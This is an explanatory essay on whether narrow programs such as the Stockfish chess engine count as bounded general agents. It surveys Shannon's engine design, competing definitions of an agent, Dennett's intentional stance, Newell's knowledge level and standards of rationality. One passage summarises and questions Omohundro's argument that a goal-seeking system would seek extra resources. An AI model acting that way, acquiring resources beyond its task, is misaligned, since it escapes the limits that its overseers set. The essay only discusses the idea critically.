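# Narrow programs, bounded general agents and standards of rationality

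## What does it mean to call a narrow program a bounded general agent?

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move. The engine Stockfish plays better than any human, even on old hardware, but it cannot do anything else, such as play draughts or answer an email. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to describe such programs in the words they use for human players. They say the engine wants to win and picks the best move it can find in the time it has. This description makes the engine look like a general-purpose decision-maker under unusually tight restrictions, or a *bounded general agent*. Whether the description is true or merely convenient depends on what the speaker means by it, and looking at how the engine works helps to clarify that.

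### How a chess engine picks a move

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the basic design that engines still follow in outline. The program first lists the legal moves. For example, its bishop routine steps outward along each diagonal and records each empty square. If it meets an enemy piece, it records a capture and stops. The program then tries each move on an internal copy of the board and removes any that would leave its own king in check. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. A program that picked from this list at random would play legal chess, but very badly. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and usually gave checkmate in four or five moves.

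To choose well, the program has to look ahead. Each of the 30 moves allows about 30 replies, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and each further pair of moves multiplies that number by about 1,000. In principle a machine could follow every branch to the end of the game, work backwards and play perfectly. Shannon estimated that a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

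So the program stops early and estimates. Shannon's sample formula for scoring a position, with Δ standing for White's total minus Black's, amounts to

$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

The letters *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and *M* counts legal moves. If White has an extra rook, two fewer pawns, one more isolated pawn and four more legal moves, the score is 5 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 in White's favour. The king's weight of 200 represents checkmate by outweighing everything else combined. Stockfish now uses a neural network to score positions, and its developers scale the result so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong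 opponent.

The program then carries the scores back down the tree, assuming each side picks its best move. This procedure is called minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

Stockfish repeats the search one half-move deeper each time. If it examined every branch, it would stall at a depth of eight or perhaps ten half-moves, so it discards more than 90% of the moves and uses the time saved to search the promising ones. At a depth of 50, version 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves per half-move. The developers acknowledge that the engine therefore misses some short forced mates that a plain, complete search would have found sooner. The depth it reaches depends on the time available. In one of the project's standard test conditions, each side has 60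 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

### Agents, environments and goals

An *agent* is a system that someone describes as choosing actions, in response to what it perceives, to reach a goal. This definition deliberately requires little of the system's internal workings. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, requires even less, defining an agent as a physical entity that we wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, whether or not it thinks. The *environment* is whatever the agent perceives and acts on. For a chess engine in a tournament, this is the board, the opponent and the clock.

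A *policy* is the complete mapping from what a system has perceived to what it does. Russell and Subramanian call it the agent function and write it *f* : **O**<sup>t</sup> → **A**, from histories of percepts to actions. A policy differs from a program, since it also depends on the computer running the program. The same copy of Stockfish has a different policy on a slower computer, because it is still searching at the moment when the faster computer has found a good move.

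A *utility function* scores outcomes. In tournament chess it gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Russell and Subramanian place it outside both the agent and the environment, as a statement of the problem that the designer wants solved, and they define the value of a policy as the utility of the history it produces:

$$V(f,E) = U(\mathit{effects}(f,E))$$

Some programs contain a copy of the utility function, but a program doesn't need one. The formula in Shannon's program instead estimates how promising a position looks, and the programmer chose it because it tends to lead to wins. The goal of winning may therefore be represented in the software, or exist only in the mind of the person who wrote the program or watches it play. An environment and a utility function together make up a *task environment*.

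A *narrow program* performs well on only one restricted kind of task, while a *general agent* can pursue many goals across many kinds of environment. The difference is one of degree, as explained in the glossary of the forum LessWrong: a language model is far more general than a chess engine but less general than a person. The chess engine Stockfish is close to the narrow end. Its official version plays standard chess and a few forms of Chess960, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, but other variants require a modified version.

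### Four kinds of limit

A *bounded agent* is one with limited time, memory, information or available actions. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays better with more time. In a test that the project reports in *Useful data*, a copy with eight times the usual thinking time won 561 of 1,000 games against an otherwise identical copy, drew 434 and lost 5. That is a lead of about 218 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results.

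Memory matters because the engine stores evaluations and best moves for positions it has already searched. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the description of a processor benchmark based on the engine, these stored results save work when the same position turns up again. In *Useful data*, cutting the memory for them from 256 to 64 megabytes made no measurable difference in games of four minutes plus 2.4 seconds per move. Cutting it to one megabyte lowered playing strength by about 95 Elo points.

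A chess engine is limited more by time and memory than by information. Both players see the whole board and every earlier move, unlike in liar's dice, where each player hides a roll. The position on the board settles whether White can force a win, but the engine usually doesn't have enough time and memory to finish the calculation. The engine does lack information about its opponent, and minimax handles this by assuming the opponent will make the strongest reply.

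The *action set* contains the actions that a model treats as open to a system. For a chess engine these are the legal moves, while a human player can also complain to the arbiter or offer a bribe. *Bounded rationality abounds in models not explicitly defined* criticises economic models that let consumers choose among only a handful of goods, a limit that is an artefact of the model. Stockfish's limit is built into the software, and it differs from a shortage of time or memory. Extra time lets the same program search further, but an extra action, such as sending a message to the opponent, would require new code to produce it and a way to score the result, which an evaluation of chess positions does not provide.

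### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a chess engine a bounded general agent may mean any of three things. The three categories and their labels are a working tool for this report, and the cited authors do not use them.

- **The descriptive claim:** one can describe the program's behaviour as the pursuit of a goal under limits.
- **The optimality claim:** the program is the best one that a limited machine could run for its task.
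- **The general-goal claim:** the program has a general goal and lacks only resources or options, so that with more of them it would pursue the goal more widely.

The descriptive claim is useful for prediction. A person who knows only that Stockfish plays to win can predict that they will lose to it, without knowing which moves it will make. Mentioning the program's limits improves the description further. The blog post *Goal-directedness* compares a strong player, Deep Blue, with an imaginary weak one, Shallow Green. If Shallow Green loses more often than it wins, "it is trying to lose" may explain its record better than "it is trying to win". The post therefore adds the player's limits to the explanation, such as a cap on the number of positions it can calculate per move. However, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) observes that any system with outputs fits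 some goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Without a further principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, the descriptive claim is true of Stockfish in a sense in which it is also true of the rock.

In the precise version of the optimality claim, a best program certainly exists. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits. It can hold only finitely many programs (roughly 2 to the power of 67 million), so at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian remarked that they were not yet ready to announce the winner. Stockfish has been tested for years, and new releases still improve on old ones. Version 14 needed about 6 times as long as version 17 to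 play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. There is no proof that the latest release can't be improved too.

The general-goal claim goes much further, because it predicts what would happen if the limits were removed. Its appeal comes from an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, which Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) summarises and attacks: if a computer has the goal of winning at chess, then anything in the way of winning is under threat, and extra resources become worth getting. For the claim to be true of an engine, the engine would need something like the persistence that *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates with a blender. Nobody says that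 a blender wants to blend apples, but we might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. The measurements above give a reason to doubt the claim, since Stockfish used its extra time and memory only to find stronger chess moves. But they did not test what an engine would do with extra actions, and whether a chess engine has a goal that would carry over to a larger action set is disputed.

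Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the next. A program could be the best possible for its machine and contain no representation of a goal. The step from the descriptive claim to the general-goal claim needs particular care, because the descriptive claim is easy to accept and the same words can express both.

### What "as well as its limits allow" leaves open

Shannon wrote that a machine of his design would play "brilliantly" up to its limits, readily sacrificing a queen if the resulting checkmate fell within its computing range. Whether he was right depends on which facts about the machine count as limits and which count as faults.

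Stockfish misses some short forced mates because it discards the first move of the sequence. Each miss is a blunder if we judge the engine by the best move in the position. But discarding moves may be exactly right if we judge it by its results over thousands of games on the same computer, since the engine can use the time saved to find more wins than it misses. We could also treat the discarding rule itself as one of the engine's limits. Stockfish then did as well as its limits allowed, but so did Shannon's random mover, because no program can fall short if every one of its features counts as a limit.

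Somebody therefore has to choose a *normative standard* for judging behaviour rational or irrational. The candidates include perfect rationality, which ignores limits on computation, bounded optimality, which compares the programs that a given machine can run, and satisficing, which accepts the first option that is good enough. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified definition of a rational agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that philosophers disagree on the more basic question of whether limits of memory and processing speed should shape a theory of rationality at all. A recent proposal for software engineering, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), takes these limits into account and would count a decision as correct if it was reasonable given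 the agent's knowledge and means. In the case of the missed mate, someone would still have to decide whether discarding the move was reasonable.

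## What separates an agent from an ordinary program?

If an agent is anything that someone describes as choosing actions to reach a goal, then describing Stockfish that way makes it an agent. Engineers have long wanted a firmer test, based on how a program is built and connected to its surroundings. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper. By 1995, the researchers Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were warning that "agent" might become a "noise term".

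### The textbook definition

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot's sensors include cameras, and its actuators include motors. A software agent perceives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by writing to the screen, a file or the network. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides drawn from the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

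Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that this definition is too broad. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, and if taking input counts as sensing and producing output as acting, then every program is an agent. The definition then doesn't distinguish Stockfish from a program that prints payslips.

This would not have troubled Russell and Norvig much. They point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the keys 2 + 2 =, but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They meant the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", and they thought AI was concerned with machines that have significant computing power and face nontrivial decisions. Stockfish fits that description, unlike the calculator. But this is a judgement about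 when it is useful to call something an agent, and it leaves Franklin and Graesser's question open.

Franklin and Graesser tested whether other definitions of the time excluded the payroll program, with little success. Pattie Maes of MIT required an agent to act autonomously in a complex, changing environment towards goals set by its designer, and Franklin and Graesser couldn't tell whether this excluded payroll. IBM required "some degree of independence", which a payroll program might have if it started itself on a certain day of the month. Another definition required action in the real world, which excludes payroll but also all other software. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that this was true of their own.

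### Franklin and Graesser's conditions

Their definition of an autonomous agent has five parts:

- The system is inside an environment and forms part of it.
- It senses that environment and acts on it by itself. Nobody else has to feed it input, or interpret and use its output.
- It does this over a period of time. A software agent, once started, typically runs until it stops itself.
- It pursues its own agenda. "Own" means less here than it seems to, because goals that a designer built in are enough.
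- Its actions affect what it senses later.

A payroll program doesn't count as an agent because its output would not normally change what it reads next time, and because it runs once and then does nothing until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that runs when the user asks for it typically doesn't count either, for the same reasons. But one that watches the user type and corrects words on the fly "might well be an agent", according to Franklin and Graesser. Both programs check spelling, so a program's task alone doesn't determine whether it is an agent.

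Sumpy, a program that maintains a Unix file system, easily qualifies as an agent. It moves through the directories, compresses and backs up files, and sleeps when the computer is busy. Franklin and Graesser also count each of the four components that perform these tasks as an agent, since each runs continuously and affects what it will sense next.

A thermostat also counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. They knew this would look odd ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes") but accepted it, as did John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who was willing to ascribe even beliefs to a thermostat. But the classification is less secure than Franklin and Graesser made it sound. Later in the same paper, they say that every agent under their definition is goal-oriented,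 meaning that it does not simply act in response to the environment, and a thermostat arguably does just that.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat is not an agent because it "merely reacts", with no internal process for evaluating alternatives, and because most people would not want to call it a true agent. The second reason is weak, since a standard textbook's slides do call a thermostat an agent. The first is better because one can check it by looking inside the device.

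### The chess engine under these conditions

In a tournament game, each of Stockfish's moves changes the position it faces next, and so affects what it senses later. Its developers gave it the aim of winning, which Franklin and Graesser allow.

The doubts about Stockfish concern its independence and continuity. A separate program, the interface, gives it each position and plays the move it returns, so it looks a lot like another entity is supplying its input and using its output. One could count the interface as part of the agent, but that means choosing where the agent ends, and Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement of agency rests on choices like this. Continuity is in doubt because the engine searches when the interface requests a move and can then sit idle until the next request, much as the payroll program does between paydays. But the engine stays in memory for the whole game,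 and the evaluations it stored during one search save work in the next, so it probably passes if "over time" means the length of a game.

Suppose a player instead gives the same engine a single position and asks for the best move. The player may never make that move, and the engine receives no new position. Stockfish then fails to be an agent for the same two reasons as the payroll program, although its code has not changed. Franklin and Graesser would accept that a chess engine can be an agent in a tournament but an ordinary program when it analyzes a single position, because they hold that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. Their example is a robot with only visual sensors, which is not an agent in the dark.

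Playing strength doesn't affect whether a chess program counts as an agent. An engine that looked one move ahead and blundered constantly would be classified the same way as Stockfish. Shannon's random mover might not qualify, but only because it is hard to say what agenda it has.

### Definitions from 2026

Language models have led to new definitions of an agent, but these have not settled the old argument. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast two of them. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which might include a chess engine such as Stockfish. Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, which excludes Stockfish because it contains no language model. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reviewed a range of definitions and found that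 most imply at least one step of program execution without user input, a condition that a payroll program easily meets.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a much higher minimum. A system must have five elements, each at least in part: a lasting commitment, perception of its situation, an appraisal of what matters in it, selection among permitted behaviours, and feedback that leads to revision. The thermostat fails on appraisal. Even partial appraisal requires a system to draw on something beyond its current input, such as memory or a prediction of an action's effects, and to weigh how much the situation matters rather than apply a fixed rule. A thermostat stores its set temperature but only compares the room with it, and Ferreira holds that a bare comparison does neither.

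The appraisal element also excludes a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations. It may refuse a harmful request or ask a clarifying question, but it bases these responses only on the current input. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations and weighs the downsides of a tool call before making it gets partial credit for appraisal, and this single change in score makes it an agent. Ferreira recognises that one borderline score can decide the verdict, and recommends that scorers mark such cases and report the alternative verdict.

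Ferreira classes a game-playing program that learns by playing against itself as an agent, but does not score a conventional chess engine such as Stockfish. Stockfish should do well on appraisal, because it predicts the consequences of candidate moves and gives them graded scores. It is weaker on commitment, because it has a method for scoring positions rather than an explicit aim of winning, and on revision, because losing a game does not change how it plays the next one. But the thermostat gets partial credit for feedback just for sensing the effect of its own switching, and by that lenient standard Stockfish probably just qualifies as an agent.

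*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* reaches the opposite conclusion by a different argument. It describes agents as persistent, autonomous and goal-directed systems that work with bounded resources in open environments. Its working definition requires a goal, a memory that lasts across interactions, an interface to the environment, and a generator that works out courses of action while the system runs. Under this definition, a language model without memory is not an agent. Neither is a Kubernetes operator, a program that monitors a cluster of computers and applies known corrections whenever the cluster drifts from its desired state. The operator works much like a thermostat, so a thermostat presumably isn't an agent either.

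A chess engine such as Stockfish works out its moves during the game instead of following moves written in advance, and it has to divide a limited amount of clock time among them. But it doesn't operate in an open environment. Engineers gave older planning software a complete formal model of its world, and the hard problem was searching within that model. An agent, on this definition, also has to work out the model as it goes, by judging which of its observations are relevant, how its tools behave and which steps it can take back. The rules of chess specify all of this for Stockfish, so it belongs with the planning software, one step short of agency on a scale that runs from fixed procedures to open-ended generation.

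Lassiter and Bent offer a compendium of criteria and tests rather than a single new definition. They group these under five dimensions of "agenticness": interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent over time). The dimensions come from an earlier paper by Bent, who treats them as matters of degree but also sets a minimum for counting as an agent. A system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and maintain some representation of its environment between interactions. Bent explicitly excludes purely reactive systems, but the compendium lists reactive architecture, which consists of condition-action rules with no internal picture of the world, as one of three common agent architectures. A thermostat therefore fails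 Bent's minimum but fits one of the compendium's types of agent.

Stockfish plans many moves ahead and keeps track of the board, but its goal of winning at chess is fixed. Bent also wants an agent to have goals that adapt to the environment "rather than having fixed optimization targets".

The table compares these verdicts. Those marked with an asterisk are stated in the sources. The others come from applying each definition to the case.

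| Definition | Payroll program | Thermostat | Chatbot without memory | Coding agent with tools | Chess engine in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligent Agents* | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | No* | Yes* | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| Ferreira | No | No* | No* | Yes* | Probably |
| *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* | No | No | No* | Yes | No |
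| Bent | No | No | No* | Yes | Probably not |

The definitions agree that the coding agent qualifies, since it acts, observes the result, revises its work and continues until the task is done or blocked. They disagree about the thermostat because Franklin and Graesser require only a loop through the environment, while the later definitions also require something inside the system, such as memory, planning or appraisal. The engine does a good deal of internal processing, but its world and its goal are narrow, which only some of the definitions treat as relevant.

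### Being an agent and choosing well

Almost none of these verdicts depends on how well a system chooses. The textbook defines agents and rational agents separately. Its rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise a performance measure, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge.

*Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Suppose it earns one point per clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, the layout is known, clean squares stay clean, and the cleaner can only move left, move right or suck. No other program then has a higher expected score, so the cleaner is rational by the textbook's standard. If it also loses a point for each movement, it is still an agent but is no longer rational by that standard, because it keeps moving between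 the two squares after both are clean, when it should stop.

The compendium includes measures of how well a system acts. For navigation, Lassiter and Bent give success weighted by path length. A run scores 0 if the system fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, it scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the system took. The final score is the average over all runs. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. That is a poor score for a navigator, but Bent's minimum requires no particular score for the robot to count as an agent.

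Ferreira comes closer to a standard for how an agent should choose. In the formal version of the theory, an agent picks the permitted behaviour with the highest expected value, and among behaviours good enough for the task, it prefers the one that changes and consumes the least. But Ferreira leaves the measure of value mostly to whoever builds the system and requires only partial selection as a minimum, so a system can choose badly and still qualify as an agent.

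A real exception comes from physics. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes:

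$$E_i = \sum_j p^i_j\,U^i_j$$

In an example from Adlam and colleagues, someone decides whether to walk to campus with a 0.8 chance of rain. Exercise is worth +5 and getting wet −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, and its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus has a higher expected utility, the agent should take the bus. Adlam and colleagues chose this concept of agency to study how people deliberate, and they don't claim it is the only proper one. They regard a thermostat as an agent only in a looser sense.

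A chess engine meets the first two requirements almost literally. Shannon's program already tried each move on an internal copy of the board, and Adlam and colleagues describe deliberation as copying one's model of the world and trying a different action on each copy. The requirement to choose reliably is harder to apply. Adlam and colleagues ask for an ability, not a perfect record, so an occasional missed mate need not disqualify Stockfish. If utility means the engine's own score at the end of its search, Stockfish automatically picks the best-scoring move. If it means the actual result of the game, nobody can say how often Stockfish picks the best move, because the best move is unknown in most positions.

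## Why does giving a program goals presuppose that it is rational?

Most engineering definitions of an agent count a system as one even if it chooses badly. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that being an agent can be separated so easily from choosing well. In their view, Stockfish is an agent if we can explain and predict its moves by attributing beliefs and goals to it, and we can't do that without assuming that it acts sensibly on them. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Dennett* use the term "interpretationist" for philosophers who treat beliefs as something we ascribe to a complex system to explain it.

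### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) introduced his version of the view with a chess computer. He imagined an opponent who wants to know the computer's next move and can adopt any of three "stances", or strategies for predicting it.

From the *physical stance*, the opponent uses the state of the hardware and the laws of nature to trace the electrical input through the machine to a move. This would work in principle, but Dennett called it a "pointless and herculean labor". From the *design stance*, the opponent assumes that each part does what it was designed to do. Someone with a copy of the program can work out the computer's move by following the instructions by hand, provided that nothing breaks. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent ignores the hardware and code, credits the computer with the goal of winning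 and information about the position, and works out which move would be most reasonable.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance. Its predictions can easily fail, because the program's opponent may be too weak a player to find the reasonable move, several moves may be equally good, or the program may have a flaw. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that the stance usually rules out ninety percent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a typical position with 30.

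Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical one. For the same computer, an opponent can use the intentional stance, a programmer improving the software can use the design stance, and a repairer can use the physical stance. His definition of an intentional system requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to explain and predict what it does, so he set aside the question of whether the computer "really" has them.

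In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) argued that the intentional stance can help even when we have a program's complete listing. We may still be unable to observe the program's current state, and a simulation of it might run a billion times too slowly to be useful.

McCarthy added a thought experiment about Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours. John Conway and Bill Gosper had shown that one can build self-reproducing computers out of such cells. McCarthy imagined these computers as robots that know the exact physics of their world and its starting state. They still couldn't calculate what the other robots were about to do, because a simulation run inside the grid is slower than the grid itself. He claimed that a robot that had to compete or cooperate with the others would need to credit them with beliefs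 and purposes, though he admitted he had no idea how to prove it.

### From a belief and a goal to a move

Suppose an observer says that Stockfish wants to win and believes that moving its queen to h7 gives checkmate. Everyone will predict queen to h7, but the belief and the goal don't entail that move by themselves. The reasoning has a hidden premise:

1. A goal alone predicts nothing. If the engine wants to win but has no information about which moves win, any legal move is consistent with its goal.
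2. Adding the belief does not yield a move either. A system could want to win, believe that queen to h7 is mate, and resign.
3. The observer must therefore assume that the system does what it believes will achieve its goal.
4. The observer must also assume that the system puts its beliefs together. If it believes that the queen attacks the king, that the king has no safe square, and that no piece can capture the queen or block the attack, it has to conclude that this is mate.
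5. So anyone who predicts an action from beliefs and goals relies on some standard of sensible inference and sensible action.

Dennett defended the fourth step with a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We predict that it will go to the cheese. But unless we assume that the mouse draws the obvious conclusion from what it sees, we can't rule out that it will do "something utterly stupid", and the beliefs we attributed to it don't help us predict what it will do. We need the same assumption to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. Unless a man wants to stay dry, his standing under a tree isn't evidence that he believes it is raining. Researchers have since proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a system wants and how well it reasons.

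The AI researcher Allen Newell made the third step a law. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed a level of description above that of the program, at which an agent has only goals, knowledge and a body that can act. Under the single "principle of rationality" that governs this level, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Rationality is thus part of what he meant by knowledge, and he found it unclear in what sense a system without rationality could know anything. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, counted a program as predictable at the knowledge level if one can use the principle to predict its behaviour.

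Reading a program's code can show whether some part of it functions as a goal, but we need the principle to identify that function, so reading the code does not avoid the assumption of rationality. Suppose a programmer names a variable GOAL and stores the word "checkmate" in it. If no part of the program consults that variable when it selects a move, the variable does not function as a goal. According to Newell, when AI researchers say that a program knows something, they mean that some structure in it holds the information and helped to select the action in the way the principle describes. Dennett made a similar point about a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. The man possesses the information in a sense, but not one that would help us predict what he does.

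McCarthy included rationality in his criteria for a good assignment of beliefs to a machine. He judged the assignment as a whole instead of defining each belief separately. The set of beliefs should contain the obvious consequences of its members, change reasonably as observations come in, be as consistent as possible, and be no larger than necessary. The machine should also be "somewhat rational", in that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. The more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better the assignment.

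McCarthy ascribed beliefs and a goal to a thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below the set temperature and off one degree above it. Its three possible beliefs were that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and its goal was that the room should be OK. He conceded that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs or goals to it. The vocabulary was more useful when the upstairs of his own house became too hot. Possible explanations were that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat had made a mistake. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck.

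The five-step argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the system is rational by any standard. The observer has only treated it as rational, and may find that the predictions fail. The argument also doesn't show that the standard must be as demanding as perfect rationality. Dennett's chess player assumed an optimal design, but Newell deliberately left optimality out of his principle of rationality. If a mate in one and a mate in five both lead to a win, the principle permits either, and the observer cannot tell which the agent will play.

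### How much rationality is enough?

The strictest standard of rationality requires a system to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. By this standard, Stockfish could believe the rules of chess only if it also believed the right answer to whether White can force a win from the starting position, which no computer has time to work out. Stockfish has no such belief, so it would not believe the rules either. By the same reasoning, no other finite machine would have beliefs, and neither would people.

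Even keeping one's beliefs consistent is too much to ask. In his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which has one line for each combination of true and false. It checks each line in the time that light takes to cross a proton. For 138 independent beliefs the table has

$$2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$$

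lines, and the computer would not finish in twenty billion years.

Newell nevertheless accepted the assumption that an agent knows everything it could infer, and defended it as an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedroom, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but badly for predicting what people know after a short time with a new set of mathematical axioms. In such cases one has to describe the search the system actually carries out. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption as a tool for prediction, but it means giving up the idea that any agent literally meets the ideal.

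At the other extreme, we can drop the standard altogether. We could then say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground and believes that the quickest way is straight down. If it lands on a table instead, we can say that it wanted to reach the table, or that it mistook the table for the ground. Because we can adjust this description to fit any behaviour, it predicts nothing that we didn't already know.

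Dennett's trained animals show part of what the stone lacks. If a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, Dennett expects the mouse to take a fifth step instead of jabbing at the air. The stone makes no such adjustment and will not roll off the table. McCarthy's preference for economy also counts against attributing beliefs to the stone, because gravity fully explains its fall.

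Donald Davidson's *principle of charity* lies between these extremes, requiring a minimum of rationality. In the 1970s Davidson, a philosopher of language, asked how one could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this was necessary because if a creature came out as mostly wrong and incoherent however we interpreted it, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs. The principle allows for plenty of particular mistakes but doesn't specify how many. Davidson would not have applied it to a chess engine, since he held that only a creature that can interpret speech has beliefs.

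Cherniak's minimum standard of rationality is lower and more explicit. An agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that its beliefs support and that would serve its goals. It must also sometimes remove inconsistencies when they arise. Missing an easy inference counts against the agent more than missing a hard one. "Some" is vague, but a finite machine can at least meet this condition.

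Dennett was uneasy about any fixed minimum standard of rationality. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), he compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves would be legal. The comparison is not quite fair to Cherniak, who did not want to count bad inferences as good ones. His question is closer to asking how many illegal moves someone can make before we stop saying that they are playing chess.

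Stich thinks we don't need the ideal of rationality. He thinks we compare other people with ourselves, so familiar mistakes cause no difficulty. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we assume that he is bad at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents.

Stich also compares two workers who fail to prevent harm. Oscar, a safety engineer, has data that logically entail a well-known sign of danger, but nobody can show this until a mathematician proves a new theorem six months after the explosion. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He sees the light flash, but it never occurs to him to order the evacuation. Both fail to draw a conclusion from what they know. We excuse Oscar, but we find Otto's story so hard to believe that we look for a hidden motive. Stich's account fits how people talk about each other better than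 Dennett's does. It is less helpful for machines, because its verdicts depend on human weaknesses that a machine may not share.

### A mate beyond the search depth

A simple chess engine that examines every line to a depth of ten half-moves is playing White and has a forced mate in eight. The mate would arrive on the fifteenth half-move, beyond the engine's search depth, so the engine wins a pawn instead and loses the chance to mate.

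The engine knows the rules in Newell's sense. Newell thought that when we say a program fails to do something because it lacks some knowledge, we mean that no amount of processing with its present code and data would produce the action. This engine would find the mate if we let it search to fifteen half-moves, with no new information about chess, so it didn't lack the knowledge. An engine whose programmer forgot *en passant*, a special kind of pawn capture, doesn't know the rules, because it will never find a mate that depends on that capture, however long it searches.

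McCarthy would probably have described even the sound engine more cautiously. He thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much, since their beliefs almost always concern particular positions rather than chess in general. He also distinguished believing a law of logic from merely using it. By the same reasoning, our engine uses the rules of chess without believing any general statement about them. This distinction makes little difference to predicting the engine's moves, and Dennett held that we can often redescribe a belief as a rule of inference, or a rule of inference as a belief.

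Whether the engine reasons badly depends on the standard. If an agent ought to act on everything its knowledge implies, the engine failed, because the rules and the position imply the mate. But we can also revise the beliefs we ascribe to it and say that it falsely believes winning the pawn is best and acts sensibly on that belief. It easily meets Cherniak's minimum standard, since it has drawn thousands of useful conclusions and missed a difficult one. In Stich's comparison it resembles Oscar, while an engine that overlooked a mate in one, which we would suspect of having a bug, would resemble Otto.

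We can say that the engine reasoned *well within its limits* only if we count its search depth of ten half-moves as a limit. That is plausible if it had no time to search deeper. If the computer had time for fifteen and the program wasted it, the depth looks like a fault in the design. We can describe the engine's beliefs identically in both cases, so we can't use that description to tell whether the depth is a limit or a fault. We also need to know what other programs could have done on the same machine.

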